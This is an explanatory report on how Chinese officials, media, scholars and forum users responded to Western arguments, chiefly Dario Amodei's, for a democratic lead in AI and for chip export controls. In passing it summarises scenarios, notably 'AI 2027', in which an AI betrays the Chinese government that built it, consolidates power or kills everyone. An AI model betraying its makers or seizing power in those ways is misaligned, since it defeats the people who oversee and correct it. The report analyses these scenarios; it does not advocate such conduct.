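# Chinese responses to Western AI leaders' calls for a democratic lead in AI

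## The argument for a democratic lead in AI, and who answers it in China

Since 2024, several American AI executives and researchers have argued that the United States and other democracies must stay ahead of China in the most capable AI systems, and that Washington should prevent China from getting advanced chips to ensure that they do. The most persistent is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. Chinese officials, newspapers, scholars, engineers and internet users have responded, and they disagree among themselves more than the official replies suggest.

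The argument is awkward to answer because Amodei, who makes it, is best known for warning that AI is dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei lists loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the risks, then immediately warns that declining to build AI may simply leave it to authoritarian powers. Three months earlier, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) had put export controls on chips in the same short list as transparency laws, as things that safety advocates ask for. A reader in Beijing or Shenzhen therefore hears from the same person that AI endangers everyone and that China should not have the best of it. Both messages may be sincere, or the talk of danger may serve to hold China back (the containment reading).

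### The argument in four steps

The argument has much the same skeleton wherever it appears:

1. Sufficiently capable AI will give whoever has it decisive economic and military power.
2. An authoritarian government would use that power to repress its own people, and perhaps to dominate others.
3. Democracies must therefore get there first and stay ahead.
4. Staying ahead means holding the rival back as well as moving fast, so democracies should withhold chips, the machines that make chips, and their best models.

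In February 2025, Jordan Schneider, who hosts the podcast ChinaTalk, asked Amodei about the first step of the argument in the interview *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (2025). Amodei answered by describing a country where ten million new people arrive, each a polymath of Nobel Prize standard. Science and the economy would speed up, he said, and intelligence analysis and the control of drone swarms probably would too.

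Amodei had first set out all four steps in "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay of October 2024. Most of it concerns AI's benefits, such as fitting 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. The passage on geopolitics proposes a coalition of democracies, which Amodei calls an "entente". *Some extracts from Dario Amodei’s 2024 essay, “Machines of Loving Grace”* (North, 2025) reprints the passage's main sentences. Amodei wants democracies to "have the upper hand on the world stage" when powerful AI arrives. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (the stick) and would offer a share in AI's benefits (the carrot) to a widening circle of countries if they support its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei also proposes blocking or delaying adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment until they find it better to accept the bargain than to keep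 competing. If all goes well, Amodei argues, the democracies may turn their superiority in AI into "a durable advantage".

Amodei also hopes that democratic governments will open channels of information that autocracies cannot block, and that uncensored AI will help individuals undermine repressive governments. A Chinese reader would be right to see this as a plan aimed at China's political system as well as its army.

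Very little of that passage is about AI being dangerous. Amodei made the link to safety in the ChinaTalk interview, when Schneider asked how someone who had warned against racing could favour export controls. He reasoned that if the two countries are level, neither will stop, because the next model is worth too much to both. If the United States is two years ahead, it can spend six months making its own systems safe and still be in front. It could gain that lead by building faster, but this would use up the time needed for safety work, whereas slowing China down would not. American companies are all bound by the same law, but Amodei described relations between Washington and Beijing as a "Hobbesian international anarchy" in which agreements might make things 10% safer. He thought such agreements worth having, and he hoped that DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory whose models had just startled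 Silicon Valley, would copy Anthropic's safety methods. He also said that the whole plan might be futile.

So the two messages are consistent in principle. The argument's weakness is that nothing in it makes the leader use the six months. American politicians already use the lead as a reason to keep going. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites House Speaker Mike Johnson's view that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Amodei had told ChinaTalk that this objection, which opponents of AI safety bills raise, was "absolutely correct". His reply is that a bigger lead would remove the objection, but politicians who fear losing a two-year lead may well have the same fear about a three-year lead.

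### Altman's version, and an early objection

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, had made a shorter version of the case in the Washington Post on 25 July 2024. His central question was whether the United States and its allies would spread AI's benefits widely or authoritarian powers would use AI "to cement and expand their power" (Losey, 2024, *The Future of AI*). He called these outcomes "democratic AI" and "authoritarian AI" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). In an interview with Axios, he called for a "U.S.-led global coalition" and complained that Washington was not serious enough (*Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024).

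Extracts from the article under the heading *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one* include concrete requests for tighter security at American AI firms to keep the coalition's lead, public-private partnerships to build computing infrastructure, and a coherent "commercial diplomacy policy" for AI. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* treats the argument as familiar and the requests as more detailed than before, with an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. The argument is indeed familiar. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council announced its aim to become a world leader in AI by 2030 and American defence contractors took notice.

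Altman's list is mostly help for American companies, while Amodei's passage is about a coalition of states and what it should do to its rivals. A commercial motive is easier to see in Altman's list, but Chinese critics later accused mainly Amodei of having one.

Neither text appears to have drawn an official Chinese reply at the time. A sharp early objection came from Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who has campaigned for years against uncontrolled AI development. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he reports that some people in American policy circles privately call the entente strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". He argues that the strategy harms American security regardless of one's view of China. Nobody yet knows how to control artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in every area), he reasons, so even the winner of the race loses. Tegmark's objection is to the third step and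 does not depend on rejecting the second, so someone who thinks the Chinese government would use AI terribly could still think the race a mistake.

### What export controls are

The fourth step depends on export controls, the US government's limits on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Washington imposed the relevant controls in October 2022. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, so the rule restricted chips based on a combination of how fast they compute and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, then made the H800, which exchanges data more slowly, and shipped it to China until Washington closed the loophole in 2023. Another Nvidia chip, the H20, was still legal in February 2025. Amodei explained to ChinaTalk that the H20 is unsuitable for training models but good for running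 them, and he wanted it banned too.

In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) judge that the controls had a modest early effect, because Chinese firms had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones to comply with the rule. By July 2025 they saw a stronger effect, and thought a shortage of high-end chips might be delaying DeepSeek's next model. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China will probably catch up in chipmaking over 10 to 15 years, but that this is almost irrelevant because the period he worries about is 2026 to 2030. The objection that the controls will only spur China to make its own chips may therefore be right about the late 2030s without refuting his argument.

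### Who answers, and for whom

In September 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson used the word "fearmongering" in dismissing Amodei. Such remarks represent the Chinese state, but they are often brief and often prompted by journalists' questions. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, warn against reading too much into this one. They argue that when someone combines a technology policy with an attack on the Chinese Communist Party, the party will respond to the attack. Events that month support this view, because Beijing also agreed to discuss AI risk. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, describes how Xi Jinping visited Washington less than two weeks after the remark, and how the visit ended with a White House announcement of a US-China dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents. English-language reports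 differ on who spoke for Beijing. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, attributes the official reply to the commerce ministry and quotes different words, so there may have been two statements.

State media, meaning outlets that party or government bodies own, have less authority than a ministry but say far more. China Daily is state-run and writes for foreigners, while Global Times is a nationalistic paper published under the party's official People's Daily. Global Times reporters answered Amodei largely by quoting experts who agreed with one another. Stan counts three in one article, including the telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang, who called Amodei's proposal groundless and hostile. Two days later, Qi's experts said that Americans who want to slow AI and Americans who refuse to are both trying to contain China. The paper does publish some range of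 views. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, focused on the point that no winner of the race can escape AI's risks. Still, the editors choose the experts, so the articles reveal more about the paper's line than about expert opinion in China.

Qiushi, the party's theory journal, carries more weight than either. In November 2026 it warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) cautions in *Trump on superintelligence* that some may read this as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and that the article does not call for slowing down. Still, Qiushi is much closer to Amodei than Global Times is on whether AI is dangerous.

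Commercial tech media are businesses that work under state regulation. Sheehan and Zhuang found that much of their coverage is fairly factual and tracks which American executive holds which position. They also publish translations. In June 2026, TMTPost (钛媒体) published a full Chinese translation of "Policy on the AI Exponential" in *Anthropic 万字 AI 治理长文* (2026). In the introduction, TMTPost is suspicious of Amodei, but for reasons that have little to do with containment. It argues that an executive who asks for shackles on the industry is in effect pushing for an unprecedented transfer of power, and that Silicon Valley's elite is rewriting the rules of human society. Many Americans would make the same criticisms. Not every translation is complete, and some leave out the passages on China.

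Many of these articles reach readers through WeChat, a messaging app on which anyone from a ministry to a hobbyist can run a public account, so readers can't tell from the label "WeChat article" what kind of source it comes from. One of the harshest attacks on Amodei to circulate there was a Global Times commentary.

University scholars matter because officials sometimes listen to them. In April 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules that would have made AI developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data. Scholars held roundtables and proposed specific changes, companies lobbied quietly, and the final version in July adopted many of the experts' suggestions, according to Singer and Sheehan. Scholars also say different things in different settings. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times that Anthropic competes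 with Chinese open-source models, which is true and points to a motive. In conversation with Sheehan and Zhuang, some influential but unnamed members of China's AI policy community expressed growing concern about the risks of the most advanced AI, and an interest in slowing its development as one response.

The remaining sources are public forums such as Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, Weibo, a microblogging service, and Xiaohongshu, a social network known abroad as RedNote. People there speak for themselves, within limits. Colville, in *How China Sees AI Safety*, describes how the platforms police their own users alongside the regulator, and how Tencent, WeChat's owner, appears to have removed videos explaining how to reach ChatGPT from China. Users know this, and many censor themselves. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the quietness of China's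 AI debate to "control, not consent". A thread full of scorn for Amodei is therefore poor evidence of how many people would disagree if it were safe to, though it is good evidence that some people feel scorn.

### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. *Rengong zhineng anquan* (AI *anquan*) can mean keeping an AI system under human control, protecting it from hackers, or protecting the state from content the system generates. In December 2024, leading Chinese AI companies signed a pledge on *rengong zhineng anquan*, which the English version translates as "AI safety and security".

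Colville examines what the regulator means by the word. Standards that the Cyberspace Administration released in March 2025 require developers to test a model against a bank of at least 2,000 questions, refreshed monthly, and to guard against 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values", including "undermining national unity", top the list. Colville concludes that a shared vocabulary partly misleads Western researchers who see the two countries converging on AI safety. Singer and Sheehan, by contrast, write that although the Chinese term referred largely to content control before the end of 2022, a growing number of senior academics close to government have since used it for catastrophic risks such as loss of human control. Both accounts can be right, because the old meaning stayed in force while the new one spread. Qiushi's warning, which came after Colville wrote, suggests that the new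 meaning has spread far.

The double meaning of *anquan* is a particular problem for Amodei. He links AI safety to American national security, and because Chinese uses the same noun for safety and security, a sceptical reader hardly needs to argue that one is a cover for the other. Singer and Sheehan cite the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, who titled an analysis with a turn of phrase common in party circles: failing to develop is the greatest threat to *anquan*. Anyone who accepts that will see a foreign plan to slow China's AI as a danger in itself, whatever its author intends.

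### The cases in order of date

- **June 2024:** Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, publishes "Situational Awareness".
- **January 2025:** Amodei writes on DeepSeek and export controls.
- **September 2025:** Anthropic stops serving Chinese-controlled companies, wherever they operate.
- **January 2026:** Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), maps the risks of powerful AI.
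- **2026:** American companies accuse Chinese laboratories of distillation (training one AI model on the outputs of another), and Anthropic publishes a paper on 2028.
- **September 2026:** Amodei calls for slowing AI and for keeping the American lead in "We Must Pace the Frontier".
- **November 2026:** Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for AI legislation.

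## "Situational Awareness" and "The Adolescence of Technology" in Chinese media

Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" (June 2024) makes a blunter case for beating China to advanced AI than Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace", published four months later. Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026) ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power. Chinese technology and finance outlets covered both essays widely. They mostly took the warnings about AI seriously and left out the passages about China.

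### Aschenbrenner's case for an American project

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than their human supervisors. By the time his 165-page essay was circulating, he had founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He forecasts AGI for about 2027 and expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to follow within a year or two.

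Aschenbrenner's chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, draws a lesson from the Gulf War of 1991. A US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed an Iraqi army of about its own size in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligent systems doing weapons research could pack decades of military progress into a few years, so a lead of one to three years in AI might give as great an advantage as the coalition had. He thinks it would probably be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. He means this as a warning about what China might do with such a lead, but he also wants the United States to get it first, and a Chinese reader can infer that China's own nuclear forces could then be vulnerable.

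Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that China could still compete in AI despite export controls, which many Americans thought had already settled the race. Chinese factories could make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's version was only two to three times worse value for money than an equivalent Nvidia chip. China had also added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and he expects power to limit the largest data centres more than chips do. China lacked the best algorithms but could steal them from American laboratories, which guarded them poorly. His most urgent remedy is therefore to secure the laboratories, whereas Amodei's is to withhold chips.

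Aschenbrenner criticizes the party harshly in the chapter, listing the deaths under Mao, the camps for Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong and the surveillance of ordinary citizens. He concludes that a dictator with superintelligence could use robot police and near-perfect lie detection to make such rule permanent, but concedes that he does not know the party's intentions. Elsewhere in the chapter he imagines biological weapons that kill "anybody but Han Chinese", a phrase that would offend many people who dislike the party.

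Aschenbrenner argues that a two-year lead, unlike a two-month one, would leave time for safety work. Amodei made the same argument in the ChinaTalk interview eight months later. Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful" because whichever side broke it first might win everything. He argues that America, once ahead, should use its lead to impose safety rules on other countries, as it did with nuclear weapons.

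The scenario in "Situational Awareness" culminates in a US government project to build superintelligence, modeled on the Manhattan Project. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) describes a project in which, by 2027 or 2028, the state absorbs the leading laboratories, the core researchers move into a secure facility, Congress provides trillions of dollars, and democratic allies form a coalition. By May 2026 almost none of this had happened. Washington had loosened its export controls, and in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200-class chips to China in return for a 25% levy.

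### Amodei's ranking of threats

Amodei therefore published "The Adolescence of Technology" while his own government was moving away from his advice. It appeared on 26 January 2026, the week after he attended the World Economic Forum in Davos (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). The essay sorts the dangers of powerful AI into five groups: systems that act against human wishes, individuals who use AI for mass destruction, powerful actors who use it to seize control, economic upheaval, and unforeseen side effects. Amodei discusses China mainly in the third group.

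In "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei lists the actors who worry him "in order of severity". The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already runs a high-tech surveillance state, which it has used against the Uyghurs. He writes that it has "hands down the clearest path to the AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare". Democracies with advanced AI come second, because their safeguards against tyranny depend partly on needing many people to carry out orders, and AI may remove that need. Undemocratic countries with large data centres come third, followed by AI companies, which Amodei admits is awkward for him to say.

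He adds that he is not singling out China out of hostility, that he admires the Chinese people, and that they are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression. He also praises Chinese dissidents, so these assurances would do little to calm the Chinese Communist Party.

Amodei's first remedy is to stop selling chips, chipmaking tools and data centres to the Chinese Communist Party. He mocks the American argument that selling chips abroad helps "America to win" by comparing it to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. He also wants firm limits on democratic governments, and would support new laws, perhaps even a constitutional amendment, against AI-powered surveillance at home. He spends several pages on abuses outside China, so it would be inaccurate to say he cares only about Chinese ones. But he also wants democracies to use their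 intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and a Chinese official could quote that line without distorting it.

### Sixty-one Chinese articles

The best evidence of how these essays were received in China comes from Duff (2026), *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat who reads Chinese, did the research on a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. He collected 61 mainland sources on four essays: Aschenbrenner's, Amodei's, "AI 2027" and "Superintelligence Strategy". "AI 2027", published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario in which the United States and China race to superintelligence. "Superintelligence Strategy", published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states may deter one another from building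 superintelligence.

| Essay | Chinese articles | Estimated readership | Share mentioning US-China competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" | 13 | hundreds of thousands | no separate figure |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | 6 | hundreds of thousands | no separate figure |
| "AI 2027" | over 20 | over 1 million | 60% |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" | over 20 | over 1 million | 18% |

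Most of the articles had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. These figures measure readership only roughly, because a view is just a click and one person may click on several articles about the same essay. Still, Duff found coverage of all four texts in large financial outlets, and found the best articles on two WeChat accounts, AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心), which each have millions of followers. Zhihu threads about Amodei's essay reached nearly 280,000 views. State-affiliated bodies showed less interest, though The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state media outlet, carried pieces on "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay, and a state-backed think tank discussed "Superintelligence Strategy".

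Duff thinks the rising number of articles may mean that powerful AI was discussed more in China after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. The kind of essay evidently also mattered a good deal. "Superintelligence Strategy", which is about deterrence, received six articles. "AI 2027", a story with dates and a possible end of the world, came out within about a month of it and received more than 20.

The tone was friendly. A day after Amodei published, AI Era ran a breathless summary that likened AI's power to a sword of Damocles and called him "gentle and elegant". One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in a car whose front has already gone over a cliff. By Duff's count, 85% of the sources, or about 52 of the 61, took no position on what they reported. He describes the overall pattern as "sympathetic", but that figure doesn't support the description, because an editor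 who summarises a foreign essay without comment may agree with it or may prefer not to state an opinion publicly.

Only 43% of the sources, about 26, mentioned competition between the United States and China. Subtracting the two smaller totals in the table leaves 42 articles on the other two essays, and the percentages fit best if 20 were about "AI 2027" and 22 about "The Adolescence of Technology". In that case, 12 of the 20 articles on "AI 2027" mentioned the competition, compared with only four of the 22 on Amodei's essay. One more article would have raised the figure for Amodei's essay from 18% to 23%, so the exact percentage means little, but the gap between the two essays is still wide.

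It may have an innocent cause. China is part of the plot of "AI 2027", so nobody can retell the story without China unless they change it. "The Adolescence of Technology" discusses China mostly in one of five sections, and a writer can describe all five dangers fairly well without naming any country. Duff did not count how often American or British articles on the same essays mentioned China, so nobody knows how unusual four in 22 is.

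His study has other limits. It records what articles contained, which may differ from what readers thought. Duff suggests that AI Era and Synced may influence Chinese policymakers and laboratory staff, and he points to earlier research by Matt Sheehan on how Chinese journalists and academics carry foreign ideas into regulation. Such influence is plausible, but a count of articles can't show that it occurred. A researcher searching in 2026 will also tend to miss articles that have been deleted, and at least one Chinese translation of an interview with Amodei has been.

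### What the editors changed

Some of the changes are slight. The WeChat account 硅星GenAI summarized Amodei's essay and mentioned "misuse for seizing power" without saying who might misuse AI. The phrase is Amodei's own heading, so the summary is vague rather than false. A Chinese headhunting firm changed more in its translation. Duff found that it replaced "CCP" with "large state entities", which could equally refer to the US government.

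AI Era published its article on "AI 2027" less than a day after the scenario came out, and Sina Finance and The Paper both republished it. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, an analysis of nine items from April 2025, translates AI Era's timeline word for word. The timeline's eight entries run from the "world's most expensive AI" in late 2025 to a system that is consolidating power in December 2027, and none mentions China. The original has China waking up to AGI in mid-2026, but AI Era's timeline skips from early 2026 to late 2026. In "AI 2027", competition between the United States and China pushes both to neglect safety despite clear warning signs, so leaving China out makes it hard to see why nobody stops.

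The heaviest edit that Duff describes is in a near-complete translation of Amodei's essay by Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), a large provider of financial news. *Human civilization faces the most severe test! Anthropic CEO warns* (2026) appeared three days after the essay and offers a "full translation" beneath a summary for investors, but it omits the paragraph on the Chinese Communist Party. Because Amodei ranks the threats by severity, the cut puts democracies at the top of the list, and a reader would conclude that he considers them the worst danger. The cut also removed his statement that he has no animus towards China and admires its people.

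The English translation of Wallstreetcn's article has other gaps, though the translation itself may have introduced some of them. AI surveillance is missing from the list of tools that help autocracies, although a later passage refers back to it. The sentences against selling chips to the Chinese Communist Party are also missing, so when Amodei mocks the arguments for "this sale", it is unclear who is selling what to whom.

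The passages Wallstreetcn kept are more surprising. They include Amodei's remark that drones could be crucial in defending Taiwan, his wish to weaken authoritarian governments from within, and his suggestion that people may no longer be able to accept dictatorship once powerful AI exists. Wallstreetcn also kept his comparison with arming North Korea and his conclusion that China is several years behind in making advanced chips and that nobody should give its AI industry a boost. A patient reader would have understood that Amodei wanted to keep chips from China, but would have missed his account of what the party in particular might do with them.

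A Chinese-language summary by Techub News for a Hong Kong finance site also keeps Amodei's chip policy but omits his accusation against the party. The summary never names China. It covers his remedies for rogue AI, bioweapons and unemployment but skips those for the seizure of power, where he opposes selling chips to the party. Near the end, however, it accurately reports his plan to slow "autocratic regimes" by denying them chips.

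### Who decided to leave China out

The details of the edits do not fit well with an order from the censors, although that would be the simplest explanation. Duff found that all four essays were freely accessible in mainland China. People there could open the "AI 2027" website without special software, even though the scenario includes a coup against the party and a Chinese AI that betrays it. AI Era published within a day, which left little time for anyone to issue instructions. The edits also differ: one translator disguised the party's name, another deleted the paragraph about it, and someone else's article kept the mention of Taiwan. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage* suggests that the censors may not have cared because they concentrate on material that could bring crowds together, which long AI forecasts with modest audiences do not do.

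Self-censorship, in which writers leave out sensitive material without being ordered to, fits better. Among the April 2025 items, those with smaller audiences were franker. The most faithful retelling of "AI 2027" appeared on Juejin, a site for programmers, and had 24 views after two weeks. It covered the theft of American models and even Taiwan, but its title called the whole thing science fiction. A blogger named Liu Wei described a Chinese AI betraying its makers, but wrote "East Big" (东大) instead of "China" and used a blogging service that is hard to run from the mainland. Writers who take such precautions have a clear idea of what could get them into trouble. The limits are not always what an outsider would expect, though. On Tencent News, another blogger kept the entry about China waking up and joked that the country had surely woken ahead of schedule.

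Duff also suggests that editors were thinking of their readers, who care more about new technology than geopolitics. This probably explains many of the short summaries. An editor with room for a dozen paragraphs on Amodei's essay may well spend them on jobs and on machines cleverer than Nobel Prize winners. Readers' preference for technology would also help explain why "Superintelligence Strategy" attracted only six articles. But it can't explain the changes made in the translations. Removing one paragraph from a text of about 19,000 words doesn't make it more entertaining, and neither does replacing "CCP" with "large state entities".

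Copying is another possible explanation for the silence about China, and it deserves more attention. Several of the April 2025 items describe "AI 2027" as 76 pages long, when it has 71, and *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage* infers that the writers were borrowing from one another. A blogger who worked from AI Era's timeline would have left out China without deciding to. If that happened often, a few cautious editors at the start could account for much of the silence. Techub News also has English phrases in the middle of its Chinese sentences, which suggests that a language model wrote at least some of the text, and the model may have made some of the cuts.

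Some of the omitted passages were not sensitive. A user of Bilibili, a Chinese video site, posted the first 46 minutes of a three-hour American podcast with two of the people behind "AI 2027". The excerpt ends before a segment called "Race with China", and *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage* treats this as a sign of editorial caution. But the excerpt also leaves out later segments on science and misaligned AI, which Chinese outlets discuss freely, so the uploader may simply not have wanted to post more.

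The same analysis proposes treating such omissions as a signal. If China's leaders came to regard AGI as a matter of national security, outsiders should see more blocking of foreign forecasts, more uniform coverage at home and an official line on AGI. The first sign was absent nine months later, when Amodei's essay was freely available despite what it says about the party. Mentions of US-China competition fell from 60% to 18%, which may reflect more uniform coverage or only the different structure of the two essays. In May 2026, four months before Beijing's hostile response to Amodei's call for a slowdown, Duff concluded that there was no coherent, state-led narrative about AGI.

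### An essay about war becomes an investment guide

"Situational Awareness" drew renewed attention in China for reasons that had little to do with its politics. Some of the 13 articles in Duff's sample came out about a year after the essay, when Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was earning returns that made him famous among investors.

Interest of this kind continued into May 2026, when the cryptocurrency site ChainCatcher published a digest by giantcutie666 (2026), *A comprehensive guide to the next decade, the AI investment bible*. It claims that anyone who understood the essay a year earlier "must have achieved financial freedom" by now. ChainCatcher is not clearly a mainland outlet, and the digest is franker than most mainland coverage. It mentions a possible attack on Taiwan, the theft of American AI secrets and the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wants for the United States. But its introduction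 to the chapter on China is oddly cautious at first, saying that "some countries" are still very competitive before naming Huawei and China a few lines later.

This is a fair reading. Aschenbrenner had started his investment firm by the time the essay was making news, and he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an investor might make a hundredfold return if markets came to believe in AGI. The forecasts useful to investors have also held up better than the rest. Dubach finds substantial support for Aschenbrenner's predictions that models would perform better with more computing time on each problem and that electricity would hold back American data centres. The government project and the coalition of democracies he described had not appeared. A Chinese investor in 2026 therefore had good reason to study the chapters on computing power and to treat the one on the free world as dated.

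"Situational Awareness" has a chapter on China that explains why Aschenbrenner thinks America must hurry, but people who know him as a brilliant stock-picker have no particular reason to look for it.

### The thread on Zhihu

The neutral articles show little about how Chinese readers react when they encounter the case against China. A Zhihu thread on "AI 2027", opened on 4 April 2025, is more useful. It drew more than 36 answers and about 155,000 views in its first days. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage* concludes that contributors were working from the English original, since the only full Chinese translation it found had hardly any readers. Several contributors also cited Aschenbrenner and Amodei.

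One contributor took the forecast more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had come true. Others called it half science fiction and suspected it was meant to influence American policy. The most common complaint was bias against China. One user, who said that 28% of OpenAI's staff were Chinese immigrants, asked why former OpenAI people hated China. A few urged Beijing to take Taiwan or be tougher on the United States.

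The complaint about bias is partly fair. In "AI 2027", Chinese agents steal an American company's model. In the ending where humanity keeps control, a small American committee gets its AI under control just in time and strikes a deal with a weaker Chinese superintelligence, so survival depends on America being ahead. But the main threat in the scenario is AI itself. The Chinese AI betrays the Chinese government, and in the other ending AI kills everyone, including Americans.

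The charge is stronger against Aschenbrenner. In his chapter he argues for American supremacy and says openly that "the United States must win". The suspicion that such forecasts aim to influence Washington is plainly correct in his case, because he asks for a government project. This does not mean he is insincere about the danger of AI, since he wants the lead partly so that the United States can use some of it to work on safety.

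Amodei answers the charge of hatred in advance by separating the party from the Chinese people and putting democracies second on his list of threats. Some Zhihu users might have found that unconvincing. Readers who relied on Wallstreetcn never saw his accusation or the assurance that came with it.

One thread on a policed platform cannot represent Chinese opinion, and people who answer questions there about English-language AI forecasts are an unusual group. Even so, the thread weakens any inference from Duff's neutral articles that people in China accept a democratic lead. The response was calm when Chinese outlets presented the danger of AI without the rivalry, but many readers who saw both together objected to the rivalry.

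No Chinese scholar appears to have published a direct reply to Aschenbrenner. The closest is an answer in the same thread by Hu Yiming, who places "AI 2027" within an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" around OpenAI. Hu grants that AI may advance quickly, but questions the scenario's assumptions about how hard it is to align AI with human aims, warns against developing AGI behind closed doors, and objects to the scenario's treatment of China, especially on semiconductor controls. Hu's criticism is more careful than the charge of hatred, and it also applies to Aschenbrenner because his plan would move the research into a sealed government facility.

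Prominent Chinese academics have been more willing to join Americans who want a treaty. In April 2026, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng took part in a panel on existential risk hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders. Duff reports that a Chinese commentary on the event ran on several sites and stressed Sanders's proposal for an international agreement like the Cold War nuclear deals.

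## Amodei's 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls

In January 2025 Amodei wrote an essay explaining the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, and defending tighter chip controls in light of it. Chinese editors could leave China out of an essay about the future of AI, but they could hardly do so with one about DeepSeek. Chinese engineers, investors and technology writers answered Amodei directly, and many of them were angry.

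### Why R1 put the controls in doubt

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's second inauguration. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, and it performed about as well as o1, which OpenAI had previewed in September. By 27 January DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Nvidia's shares fell about 17%.

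DeepSeek had reported spending about $6 million to train V3, the model on which it built R1. If a Chinese laboratory could nearly match the best American models for that sum, then either chips were reaching China despite the export controls, or China could manage without the restricted chips. A week before R1's release, the US Commerce Department had published a framework for controlling the spread of AI around the world. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes American policy swinging within that week from "extreme confidence to creeping self-doubt". Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress, because its engineers were learning to use limited computing power more efficiently.

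Amodei had already urged the incoming administration to adopt strong export controls in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), which he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, published in The Wall Street Journal on 6 January. They expected AI from the leading laboratories to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners by 2027, and argued that Huawei's best chips were well short of Nvidia's and that China might not be able to make enough of them. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published on 29 January, Amodei claimed that R1 had made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago".

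### An expected fall in costs

Amodei begins by observing that models get steadily better as developers spend more on training them. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods lower the cost of every level of performance, so an idea that doubles efficiency lets a developer reach 40% for $5 million. He guesses that such gains cut the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold each year. Because smarter models are worth so much, companies put the savings into training them and keep spending more.

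Amodei applies this trend to V3, which DeepSeek trained in late 2024. Anthropic had trained its comparable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, seven to ten months earlier for "a few $10M's". After roughly a year of normal progress, a model as good as Sonnet should cost about a quarter as much to train. V3 was somewhat worse than Sonnet, and Amodei allows another factor of two for that, so a V3 that cost an eighth as much as Sonnet would be on trend.

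Amodei's arithmetic is sound, but it depends on figures that only he could supply. At $6 million, V3 is on trend if Sonnet cost no more than $48 million, which fits "a few" tens of millions. Without the allowance for V3's lower quality, the limit falls to $24 million, and DeepSeek may well have beaten the trend. Amodei calls the allowance generous to DeepSeek, but his conclusion is less secure without it. Still, people who disliked his essay agreed with him on this point. The American AI critic Gary Marcus, in *AI Geopolitics debate!*, and the Chinese engineer who wrote the best-known rebuttal both thought American companies would soon have made the same savings.

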